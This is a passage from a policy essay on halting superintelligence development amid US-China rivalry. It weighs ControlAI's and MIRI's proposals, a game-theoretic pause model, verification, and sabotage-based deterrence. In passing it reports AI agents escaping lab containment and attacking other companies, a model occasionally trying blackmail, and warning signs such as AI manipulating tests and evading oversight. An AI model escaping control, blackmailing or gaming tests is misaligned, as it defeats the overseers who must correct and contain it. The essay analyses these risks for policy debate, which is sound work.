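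The division between superintelligence and its precursors is hard to write into one country's law. If the law leaves precursors alone, prosecutors have little to act on until somebody has built a superintelligence. They could prosecute companies that openly say they are building one, but companies would then presumably stop saying so. Leahy and Alfour already accuse Anthropic of using euphemisms such as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a ban would work mainly against people who admitted what they were doing, though it might still scare off investors and give employees a reason to report their employers.

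ControlAI's international plan has stronger enforcement and would restrict more of ordinary competition. Leahy and Alfour suggest export controls against countries that build data centers above a certain size. They also suggest sanctions, tariffs or trade embargoes against countries that automate too much of their economies or put general-purpose AI into military command systems. These measures would penalize countries for doing well in Beall's first race. They would apply only under an agreement that China had joined, so the United States would not be restricting itself alone. But a hawk who supported the ban in order to keep military AI might not expect that using general-purpose AI in command systems could bring sanctions.

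### Why MIRI's draft agreement limits computing

The international protocol on blinding lasers, which Scher and colleagues quote, is a precedent for banning one use of a technology and leaving the rest. It prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness but lets armies keep lasers for other purposes. However, it does not try to stop anyone from testing a blinding laser or making one by accident. The MIRI researchers think one accidental superintelligence could be fatal, so their agreement has to take effect earlier in development.

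Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A ban can't rely on that definition alone, because an inspector could not safely test a finished system for that ability, and nobody can reliably predict before training what a system will be able to do. They say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they settle for limiting computing power because it is relatively easy to define and measure, and because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Their draft also legally presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, which uses a count of arithmetic operations in place of evidence of intent.

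An owner could keep at most 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At 50 percent utilization, those chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and someone cheating with a small hidden cluster would have to run it for a long time. At the same utilization, a large data center with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in under three hours.

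The limit would rule out a new model on the scale of V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so the low limit leaves room for error. Scher and colleagues compare the limit with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on warships required the naval powers to scrap dozens they already had.

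### Systems close to the line

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects to the idea of a race with a finish line. It describes AI development as continuous, with no single threshold that confers omnipotence. This is a criticism of people who expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage, but it also makes it harder to separate the commercial race from the race to superintelligence, since the first may gradually turn into the second. Governments can still set a limit on a continuous scale. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, although a 151-kiloton test would have been hardly more dangerous. Countries have to agree on where to set such a limit, and that choice determines what each gives up.

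The first case is a frontier model that can do AI research without human help. When a member asked Beall for a red line, he chose this kind of system, one able to "build itself and build its successors". He wanted the government to begin testing and evaluation at that point, which is less than a ban. Under ControlAI's definitions, such a model would probably be a precursor, because it is a tool for making superintelligence and might not yet be superintelligent itself. If so, a ban adopted by the United States alone would leave it legal. The MIRI draft has the most cautious rule, since Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research.

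A company or government in the first race would also especially want this model. If it could improve its successors, its owner might pull ahead in everything from drug design to missile defense. Beall drew his red line in response to a question that began with how America could harness automated AI research while denying it to China. Jack Clark of Anthropic, another witness, replied that no one would want an AI system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail, and that a country that neglected this problem would lose the race. Both men saw danger in the capability, but Clark treated safety as a condition of winning with it. The line also has no clear crossing point, because a program that helps engineers write code can gradually take over their work.

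The MIRI draft would restrict large military training runs. Suppose the Pentagon wants to train a model for planning missile defenses, using 5 × 10²³ operations. Beall would put this in the first race, and ControlAI would call it disarmament if the United States alone forbade it. Under the draft, the Pentagon would first have to report the run to the agreement's technical body and give that body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. The American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve the run in writing. The draft includes protections against leaks of classified data, but these would reassure few generals. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations would be banned outright.

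The technical body could grant an exception, though Washington and Beijing would each have a veto. The draft lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples, along with other activities that the body's director judges safe. A general exemption for military training would please hawks, but China could use it too, and it would be the obvious place to hide a superintelligence project. Small models for narrow purposes, such as guiding a drone, might stay under 10²² operations and need no permission. The military uses most likely to be affected are those that need broad reasoning, which are also the closest to the systems the ban is meant to prevent.

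A fixed limit would allow steadily more capable systems if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. This year, the inspectors could approve a model trained with 9 × 10²³ operations, just under the limit. If the trend continued, the same run would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations today after one year, and 8.1 × 10²⁴ after two, about twice what DeepSeek used to train its R1 model.

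The drafters could respond by lowering the limit each year, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both wrong and impractical. The draft tries to avoid this by restricting research, and it allows monitored runs to use only approved methods. These restrictions extend the halt from large machines to the work of thousands or tens of thousands of researchers. ControlAI's own point about GPT-2 also supports restricting research, because if algorithms can make up for missing data centers, they are precursors too.

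### How much competition would remain

Each of these cases supports the main objection to the framing, which is that a government can enforce a ban on superintelligence only by restricting its precursors, and the first race is over those precursors. Beall told the committee, while arguing for tighter controls on chips sold to China, that the competition for AI is fundamentally a competition for computational resources. If he is right, an agreement that limits how much computing Americans may use for training also limits them in the race he promised they would win.

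The MIRI draft would restrict more than training. Its technical body would have to approve every planned transfer of AI chips, within or between countries, and either founding power, the United States or China, could veto its decisions. Beall's plan to spread American AI systems among allies would then depend partly on Chinese consent. Scher and colleagues are open about such drawbacks, and they never promised hawks that the rivalry would go on as before. Presenting the halt as American security does make that promise, so people who present it that way have to justify the promise despite these restrictions.

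Hawks also suspect that limits of any kind would favor China. NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank, contends that Beijing favors international controls on AI partly because it knows it is behind, especially in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend. NIPP (2026) also predicts that China would cheat, which is a question about verification.

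Advocates can reply that an agreement to stop would hold China to the same limit. Chinese companies could not train anything to match the best American models already in use, so a halt might preserve the American lead in models for as long as it lasted. Beall gave hawks a helpful way to think about this when he told the committee that each country's velocity relative to the other's is what counts. But the reply works only while American models stay secret. If Chinese spies copied the best one, that lead would be gone, and no American company could train a larger successor. A halt would therefore make the "protect" part of Beall's program more important. It would also prevent the United States from using its present advantages to extend its lead, which is a real loss for anyone who thinks it would have succeeded.

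A second reply is that much of the first race is about using AI. Beall wanted America to dominate through "adoption and diffusion" as well as by building AI, and complained that bureaucracy kept it from soldiers and intelligence officers. Under the MIRI draft, companies and agencies could go on running existing models, and large data centers could stay in private hands under monitoring. The two countries could still compete to use those models in factories, hospitals and armies. This may bring gains for years, since organizations usually take a long time to learn to use a new technology. This is the advocates' best answer, and it covers much of what hawks want, though not better general models. ControlAI's proposed penalties for automation and military command systems would further narrow the uses left open to competition.

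The advocates might also ask for looser limits. Scher and colleagues say that negotiators could change the thresholds. A ban that began at 10²⁶ operations would interfere with fewer commercial and military projects than one that began at 10²⁴, which would make the framing more accurate. But it would also make the halt less reliable, because it would leave less margin if a dangerous system arrived earlier than expected, and nobody knows how large an increase would be safe.

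The United States and the Soviet Union limited their largest nuclear tests while competing in nearly everything else, which is somewhat encouraging. But bomb materials were easier to separate from ordinary industry than chips and algorithms are. Thomas Mahnken, the third witness at Beall's hearing and the head of a defense think tank, said that nuclear export controls had worked pretty well because they covered a well-defined set of technologies known to very few people. Chips and algorithms have far more users, and a cap on training would affect businesses that have no interest in superintelligence.

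ControlAI's remaining answer is the conditional agreement, which would protect the American position relative to China, and that may be what hawks care about most. But under the agreement's article on training, both countries would still have stopped competing to train more powerful general models, so "compete everywhere except on superintelligence" would overstate how much competition remained. Advocates could more accurately promise competition in using AI and in building small or specialized systems.

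## An agreement that does not rest on trust

Opponents of a mutual halt say that nobody can trust Beijing to keep one. Some advocates agree, and reply that the United States should sign only an agreement that would protect it even if China meant to cheat. This reply suits the security framing because advocates don't have to defend the Chinese government's good faith. It also has respected precedents in Cold War arms control. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies, and Ronald Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" so often that Mikhail Gorbachev teased him about it when they signed a missile treaty in 1987.

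Leahy and Alfour borrow the proverb for ControlAI's proposal, although they want the proposal to rely very little on trust. They write that the United States cannot expect its adversaries to obey a ban "from the goodness of their heart". Their regime has three mechanisms, which solve different problems and can fail independently.

Verification lets each country check whether the other is complying. An entry condition makes the agreement conditional by delaying the limits until the main rivals have accepted them. Penalties make a country worse off if it is caught cheating. Leahy and Alfour would have the provisions start once "a critical mass of actors" had joined. A critical mass could form without China, so a cautious senator would want the text to name China. They suggest trade penalties, and they also hold that countries have a legitimate right to self-defense against any country that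 pursues superintelligence. They do not say what that right would permit, but it could include military force.

### A defection, month by month

Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty with all three devices, and China later cheats. This scenario is invented except for the catch-up time, which is close to a figure from the economist Li Gan. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates that a secret program started a year into a pause would need 8.6 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models.

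| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both governments sign. Nobody has to stop anything yet. |
| 4 | Both have ratified the treaty and declared their large data centers. |
| 6 | Inspectors finish checking the declarations, and the limits take effect in both countries. |
| 18 | China starts training a powerful model in a data center it never declared. |
| 22 | Inspectors trace a batch of missing chips to the site. |
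| 23 | China refuses them entry. The United States cuts off chip exports and raises tariffs. |
| 24 | American companies resume training. |
| 27 | The Chinese program would overtake the American models if they were still frozen. |

Without the entry condition, American companies would have had to stop in month 0 and stay idle for six months while China completed the formalities, or indefinitely if it never did. But the entry condition does not protect against the secret data center, because both countries have joined the agreement by month 18.

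Without inspectors, Washington would depend on satellites and spies, which might not detect the program until the new model was already in use. Penalties would then come too late to preserve the American position.

If the treaty had inspectors but no penalties, Washington would know everything in month 22 and the Chinese program would finish anyway. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a similar failure between the world wars, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, as a warning against agreements on AI. According to the paper, the other powers knew that Germany was cheating but lacked the political will to enforce the terms, so better inspectors would not have helped.

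Even when all three devices work, the scenario ends with both countries racing again. The treaty has kept the United States from falling behind, which is what hawks fear most, but it has not prevented superintelligence. Someone who thinks neither country could control a superintelligence needs the treaty to deter cheating.

### Wagman's warning signs and brakes

Shlomit Wagman formerly headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards in that field. In May, Wagman (2026) urged governments to call in experts who had coordinated countries or commercial competitors that did not trust each other. By September she had a more definite proposal. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two countries don't need to agree about privacy, censorship or military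 AI, because neither gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or build their own successors.

Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on a list of warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in computing use. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause before anyone reached it. She concedes that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying becomes the rational choice.

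Under this plan for pacing, AI companies could keep training larger models for years. That makes it easier to sign than a halt but in one respect harder to check. If a halt limited computing, an inspector who found a huge training run would have found a violation. Under Wagman's plan the run might be legal, and the two governments would have to agree on what it meant. Most of the signs would appear first inside a company's own laboratory, and the country closest to a breakthrough would have the most reason to dispute them. Wagman makes a related point, that independent evaluators inside companies do not solve the problem between rival states.

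### How long inspections can sustain a pause

Gan asks when two selfish governments would agree to a pause, pay for inspections and then comply. His model covers a 36-month pause in frontier development, during which safety research continues. One government, the follower, starts six months behind the other, the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, catching up takes 12 months instead of six, because the follower had been getting about 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less left to learn from them as the gap closes.

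The leader's safety margin shrinks during the pause even if everyone complies. Gan assumes that companies keep installing chips, doubling computing power every six months. A program that broke out later would have more chips and catch up faster, which is why his title refers to a clock.

He then assigns invented values to the possible outcomes, the same for each country. A pause that both sides keep is worth 2.5, and a secret advance that the rival fails to answer is worth 3.2 to the cheater. An open race is worth 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts and the cheater gets only 1.0, the value of a race. If the probability of being caught is *q*, cheating is worth an average of 1.0 × *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*). This equals 2.5, the value of keeping the pause, when *q* is about 32 percent, so a one-in-three chance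 of detection is enough to deter cheating.

Inspectors have to reach that chance of a finding before the follower catches up. Gan measures the intensity of inspection by *m*, the average number of findings inspectors would make per month if a country were cheating. Over a window of *w* months, the chance of at least one finding is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 percent when *m* × *w* is 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires more intense inspection. For each country, a pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, before subtracting 27 × *m* for the burden of inspection, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. At that maximum, the window has to be at least 6.89 months.

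| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Inspection needed (*m*) | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspections that could deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth, and both countries would rather race. If inspections cost half as much, the catch-up time needs to be only 3.45 months, and cooperation holds at least through month 31.8. At that point a cheater could not catch up before the pause's scheduled end, and the model no longer applies. If inspections cost twice as much, the two countries never reach an agreement, because the catch-up time would have to be almost 14 months and is only 12 at the start.

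These dates are not forecasts, because Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides his main values. He also assumes that whatever inspectors find is true and public, and that a country gains a decisive advantage just by overtaking its rival's frozen models. If that advantage went instead to whoever first built AI that surpassed human experts in every field, the follower's secret program would not win it in his example, because the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first.

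In a halt with no scheduled restart, growing computing power would eventually make any fixed inspection budget inadequate, because the catch-up time keeps falling toward zero. The *AI Futures Project*, a forecasting group whose scenario supplies several of Gan's inputs, proposes a five-year pause, far longer than his example can sustain without cheaper inspections or other help. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop shrinking if the follower's research capacity stopped growing, so advocates of a halt have a reason to limit the stock of chips as well as training runs, as MIRI's draft does.

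A slow response also shortens the time an agreement can last. If the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, the date moves to month 10.9. Congressional hearings before a response could use up much of the time gained through inspections. An agreement can last longer, to month 25.5 in the example, if both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, because this makes the pause more valuable.

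The size of the American lead matters too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind, close to Gan's assumption, and estimates that it would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The second estimate also supports Gan's view that China depends heavily on American progress. The article concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat on its own and keep its lead. That argument concerns pacing, however, and an open-ended halt would eventually use up any lead. Gan calculates that China could catch up in 4.4 months if it were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the United States. At his basic inspection cost, an agreement would then be impossible from the first day.

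A 32 percent chance of detection would be hard to defend before the Senate Armed Services Committee, because a government that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. It complies only because it prefers the safe pause to that gamble. To cut the chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause, inspectors would need an *m* of about 0.19, which would cost over three times what either country gains from cooperating. Under the security framing, the agreement is supposed to work against a determined cheat, but in this example the affordable inspections would deter only a government that places a high value on the pause.

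Deterrence in the model depends on the threat to resume the race, which creates another problem for people who think superintelligence is uncontrollable. The invented values make a race dangerous but tolerable, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. When Gan substitutes the risks of the scenario behind his other numbers, in which a race ends in catastrophe about 80 percent of the time, the leader would at first rather let China pull ahead than restart. China would know this and could cheat freely. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, when a race looks survivable enough. At the basic inspection cost, cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. As advocates persuade Washington that building superintelligence is suicidal, they weaken its threat to build it, so they need penalties that a frightened government would still carry out,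 such as trade sanctions.

### What inspectors miss and what they see

Inspectors can verify hardware more easily than research. A frontier data center is large, gives off a lot of heat, uses a lot of electricity, and contains thousands of purchased chips. An improved training method might fit on a few pages. Inspectors could certify every chip in China while a small team worked out how to train much more capable models on the same chips.

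Gan's clock counts chips but not better algorithms, so it probably runs too slowly. The MIRI researchers cite a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. If that continued in secret, it and Gan's growth in chips would together double effective computing power roughly every three and a third months. When Gan tests a doubling time of three months, cooperation lasts only to month 10.9. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that undetected software progress could shorten an agreement by several months.

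Dodge and Hochberg think verification is close to hopeless. They note that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a phishing attack at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of their paper. The example is a good objection to a treaty that forbids certain uses of AI, but a weaker one to a limit on training, because training needs machinery that inspectors can see. Their evidence on smuggling is more relevant to a halt. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over an alleged scheme to misstate the destination of servers with restricted Nvidia chips. If governments lose track of chips today, inspectors may later have to look for data centers that nobody declared.

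Closer inspection could reveal more, including the code that companies run and the research their employees do, but it would also reveal more to China. Leahy and Alfour accept that adversaries would check American compliance. They see this as an advantage, because Beijing would be less likely to escalate out of fear of a secret American project. An advocate who has promised to protect American sovereignty may find it awkward to explain why the treaty would let Chinese officials into the country's most valuable laboratories.

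Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. His inspection cost covers only resources, so stolen secrets and political resentment would add to it. Doubling the cost rules out any agreement in his example, so a government that valued its secrets as highly as the inspectors' budget would not sign.

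Under the 1987 missile treaty, which Reagan signed, Soviet inspectors lived for years near a rocket factory in Magna, Utah, and few Americans now remember this as a surrender of sovereignty. The inspectors mainly watched what left the factory, so they could check whether it was shipping banned missiles without learning how to build one. Inspectors under an AI treaty could similarly count chips and measure electricity use from outside the server rooms. These checks would protect American secrets, but they would miss software progress.

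Dodge and Hochberg also unintentionally give sovereignty-minded Americans a reason to accept inspectors. They say American companies would mostly obey a treaty because domestic law would back it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. If so, an agreement without inspections would bind mainly the United States, and inspections would help America more than China.

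### Why China might refuse second place

All of this assumes that China wants to sign, but its public response to recent American calls for a slowdown was hostile. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports that the Foreign Ministry dismissed Dario Amodei's appeal as fearmongering and that the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called it a Cold War playbook.

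According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China and to maintain a democratic lead "as large as possible". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that he wanted China to slow down and stay behind. The Brussels Times adds that China is narrowing the gap in advanced models and building power plants much faster than the United States, so a slowdown now would limit China just as its advantages began to matter.

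When advocates of the security framing tell hawks that a halt would preserve the American lead, they also tell Chinese officials, who read American newspapers, that it would preserve China's disadvantage. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes an exchange in Beijing in which the American columnist mentioned that Washington and Moscow took more than ten years after the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis to start working together on nuclear weapons. His Chinese counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviets. A column in Jewish World Review suggests that Chinese officials already take AI risks seriously and that the harder task is to persuade them that "AI safety" does not mean holding China back.

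In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) start from the same difficulty. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual one. The threat attaches a penalty to staying out of the agreement, which verification, entry conditions and penalties for cheating cannot do.

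Advanced chips are the obvious thing to restrict. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that Chinese analysts privately admit their AI companies would suffer greatly without American chips, despite officials' public talk of self-reliance. China cannot make enough advanced chips to meet its own demand. The article also argues that if American politicians slow their own companies, Beijing should expect them to force Chinese ones to slow down too, because otherwise they would be accused of handing China a victory.

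But China can also restrict supplies that the United States needs, including rare earths for missiles and drones and many of the components in American data centers. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, Chinese retaliation in last year's trade war was so effective that Trump backed down. He has since tightened some chip rules, including one in November on overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, though GZERO describes that rule as calibrated to avoid antagonizing Beijing too much. Chinese leaders therefore have some reason to expect him to give way again.

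This kind of threat also needs to come with a promise. If the United States intended to restrict chips whether or not China signed, as Amodei's combination of pacing and export controls implies, China would gain nothing by signing. Washington would have to offer to lift some restrictions in return for a deal, and many hawks would regard that as the real concession. They would have a point if the halt also limited chips, since inspectors would have to keep track of every additional chip sold to China.

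The terms of a halt could also ease the problem of second place. GZERO judges China to be ahead in open-source models, in bringing AI into government and industry, and in power generation. A halt that froze the training of frontier models but left countries free to use existing ones would keep competition open in some of the areas where China is strongest. Beijing might find those terms tolerable, but American hawks would have to decide whether they could still support a halt on that basis.

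### Beijing's own proposals

In 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg describe as a structure in which Beijing sets the rules. They suspect that China would use it to obtain technology and slow down the leader in AI. Shortly after their paper appeared in July 2026, a group of 29 countries that did not include the United States signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the organization, with its headquarters in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

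Their account of China's motives does not fully fit its conduct, because Beijing attacked a slowdown when American companies proposed one. The account and the conduct are consistent if China likes rules it can shape or ignore but dislikes limits that would bind it. In that case, its enthusiasm for global governance is not evidence that it would accept inspectors.

Advocates of a halt can share this suspicion, since a Chinese-led club for technological cooperation is very different from a treaty that puts inspectors in Chinese data centers. The entry condition also lets them test Beijing's intentions. China would have to declare its facilities and admit inspectors before any American company stopped work, so the United States would lose very little if China refused. Compliance would be weaker evidence of China's intentions than refusal, because a government that planned to cheat could still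 open most of its data centers and hide one.

### Whom the United States would still have to trust

Some supporters of cooperation think that two rivals need at least some trust. A Brookings article on reducing urgent AI risks proposes postponing red lines and restrictions on releasing models until regular contact between experts has restored "a minimum level of trust". A paper hosted by Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, points out that when two countries are suspicious of each other, one may mistake the other's technical failure for a deliberate act.

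Something similar could easily happen under a halt. Suppose that AI agents at an American company escaped a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, and began using computers elsewhere without permission. Chinese inspectors might report a secret training program, while the company would say it was an accident. Beijing would have to decide whom to believe as its time to respond ran out. Gan's model has no such cases because its inspectors never make mistakes.

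The framing succeeds in removing the need to believe Chinese promises. An American senator could think Xi Jinping would break any agreement if he could and still vote for this one. But the senator would have to trust inspectors to find a hidden program in time and distinguish it from an accidental violation, and trust a future president to act on their findings. Some of this trust is easier to justify than trust in Beijing, since Congress can question American inspectors, test them with staged violations and replace them. A future president's resolve is harder to test, and the Versailles powers lacked that resolve when Germany violated the treaty.

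China would need its own reasons to rely on the agreement. It would have to believe that the United States would admit inspectors to American laboratories, lift trade restrictions as promised, and keep the agreement after the next election. Negotiators would have to cover all of this in the treaty, although an American speaker can leave it out of a speech about not trusting Beijing.

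## The opposing security argument: keep the lead

Many opponents of a halt agree that AI threatens national security, and conclude that the United States should keep building it. President Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, rejects the first premise of the advocates' argument. Other opponents accept parts of the argument but maintain that control is achievable, that the first country to build a superintelligence would gain something, or that stopping is not the best defense.

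### A Chinese superintelligence would be worse

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the best-known remark in favor of keeping the lead when he told Elon Musk on his podcast in 2025 that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Cruz had asked Musk about the risk of "killer robots annihilating humanity", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Musk had put the odds of a machine takeover within ten years at 20 percent, or maybe 10, according to Government Technology.

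A robot that annihilates humanity would kill Americans too, so which country built it matters only if it obeys somebody. Nellis (2026) gave the obvious answer in his title, *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*. But Cruz was assuming that somebody would build the robots anyway. Nellis, who sold an AI company last year, also thinks that nobody will un-invent the technology, and he wants rules for American AI rather than a halt.

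Cruz gave a fuller explanation in September, according to El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*. He said the Chinese were going at full speed without safety limits, and that most technology leaders put the United States only about six months ahead. If the government shut down the American AI industry, he argued, China would catch up, take a large lead and leave the United States without the tools to defend itself.

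This argument works even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. A country that stopped at its 2026 models might have to defend its banks and power grid against attackers using Chinese models from 2028. That is a serious objection to a training limit like MIRI's if the United States adopted it alone. The objection is much weaker against a limit that China also kept, or against ControlAI's domestic ban, which would let companies build everything short of superintelligence.

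Cruz's complaint about Chinese safety also suggests a more careful case for going first. Suppose an American superintelligence had a 10 percent chance of escaping control and a Chinese one had a 30 percent chance. If the world were certain to get exactly one, even an American who fully accepted the danger should want the United States to build it. But if China then built its own, and the two risks were independent, the chance that at least one escaped would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 37 percent, compared with 30 percent if only China had built one. Going first would therefore make the world safer only if the United States could use its superintelligence to stop China's. The United States would also have to remain more careful than China while hurrying, which is hard to take for granted after this year's escapes from American laboratories.

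Other arguments concern what China would do with a system it controlled. Cruz said in June that the winner's values would "suffuse AI", so a Chinese victory would spread surveillance, propaganda and social control. Townhall's *Ted Cruz* (2026) reports that he conceded American technology companies would still be bad actors, but said he would rather take on their excesses than a communist government. This is a good answer to ControlAI's warning about an enemy within, because American voters and courts can restrain a company but not Beijing. The answer would fail if a company came to control an AI system more powerful than the government.

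Senator Jim Banks of Indiana expects China to "seize the moment and dominate us" if it wins (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also worries about the countries China would share its best AI with (House Select Committee on the CCP, *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race*, 2025). Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told the committee in April 2026 that Iran had just used weapons with Chinese AI against American forces. A halt on training would not take back technology that China had already shared.

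House Speaker Mike Johnson is less specific about the harm. He said in September that America would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, and he called losing "a threat to every single American", according to Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings*. He proposed that Congress meet with the heads of the AI companies instead. Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ* reports that he also told journalists the companies were free to slow down voluntarily. But if slowing down loses the race, it does so whether Congress or a company decides to slow down. Johnson could answer that a company can speed up again as soon as China gets close, while Congress might take months to repeal a law. That is a reason to write an exit into the law, as a conditional agreement would.

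In the Washington Examiner's *Trump sees the China threat* (2026), Representative Brian Babin of Texas argues that the race will help decide who leads the world economy, makes the next scientific breakthroughs and sets technical standards. He doesn't discuss loss of control. American AI companies attracted about $194 billion in venture capital in 2025, roughly three-quarters of the world total. Babin wants Congress to remove barriers to these companies, and his own bill would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for preparing government data for AI training. He could accept everything advocates believe about superintelligence and still want this bill. A ban on superintelligence alone would not interfere with it, but MIRI's limits would, because better data is less useful when nobody may train a large new model on it.

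### Better security under existing law

On September 11, 2026, the America First Policy Institute published a report on cyberattacks by AI agents. Between April and August, experimental agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken out of their companies' containment and attacked the systems of at least ten other companies. ControlAI could have used the same facts to demand a ban. Four days after publishing the report, the institute said that America must win the AI race and that the government should address legitimate security risks "through existing authorities".

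The America First Policy Institute's earlier *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (2026) acknowledges that autonomy and the ability to use tools make agents useful but also "hard to control", so many companies and government agencies are putting off using them. If better security would let these organizations adopt agents sooner, then loss of control is an engineering problem that holds America back, and fixing it helps America win the race.

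Under this approach, isolated networks and closer monitoring would protect the country whatever China did, without a treaty or Chinese inspectors. They would be worth paying for even if superintelligence never arrived. Someone who takes this position can accept that present systems escape and disagree only with the claim that engineers will keep failing to contain them.

Advocates of a halt can reply that three of the world's richest laboratories failed to contain agents far weaker than a superintelligence. Engineers can learn from failures they survive, but they might not survive a first failure to contain a superintelligence.

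The government's existing powers may also be weaker than they sound. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but a federal court set the designation aside on August 27, less than three weeks before the institute's statement. The institute disagreed with the ruling because it thinks the armed forces face too much uncertainty when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. If courts can overturn such decisions, the government may need new laws even for dangers well short of superintelligence.

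In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute also wants the government to study where AI is heading, partly so that it can remove regulations before they cause shortages. The paper suggests that a small office tracking the growth of computing could have foreseen the industry's energy shortage years earlier. The same office could watch for signs that control of AI was failing, so advocates of a halt have a reason to support it too.

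### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, share most of the advocates' premises. They think that loss of control is "highly likely and the default" if people let AI systems automate AI research at full speed, and that even a superintelligence controlled by one country would threaten its rivals' survival. But they reject a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work.

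Hendrycks and colleagues propose to rely instead on a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a country that tried to dominate the others with AI would expect them to sabotage the project, much as each side in the Cold War, under mutual assured destruction, expected to perish in any nuclear war it started. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, because AI projects are much easier to sabotage than to protect.

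The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would start by reading the developers' messages. Hackers or compromised employees could then secretly spoil a training run or make chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. If that was not enough, a government could openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply, first through the internet and then with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect missiles would probably be unnecessary.

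A government could try to hide its data centers underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise the data centers, and rivals could sabotage them during construction.

To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, to build large data centers far from cities, and to agree not to fortify them. They cite as precedent the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses so that each remained vulnerable. The United States and China would still compete in AI, including military AI. The standoff might postpone superintelligence, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't want it to last for decades.

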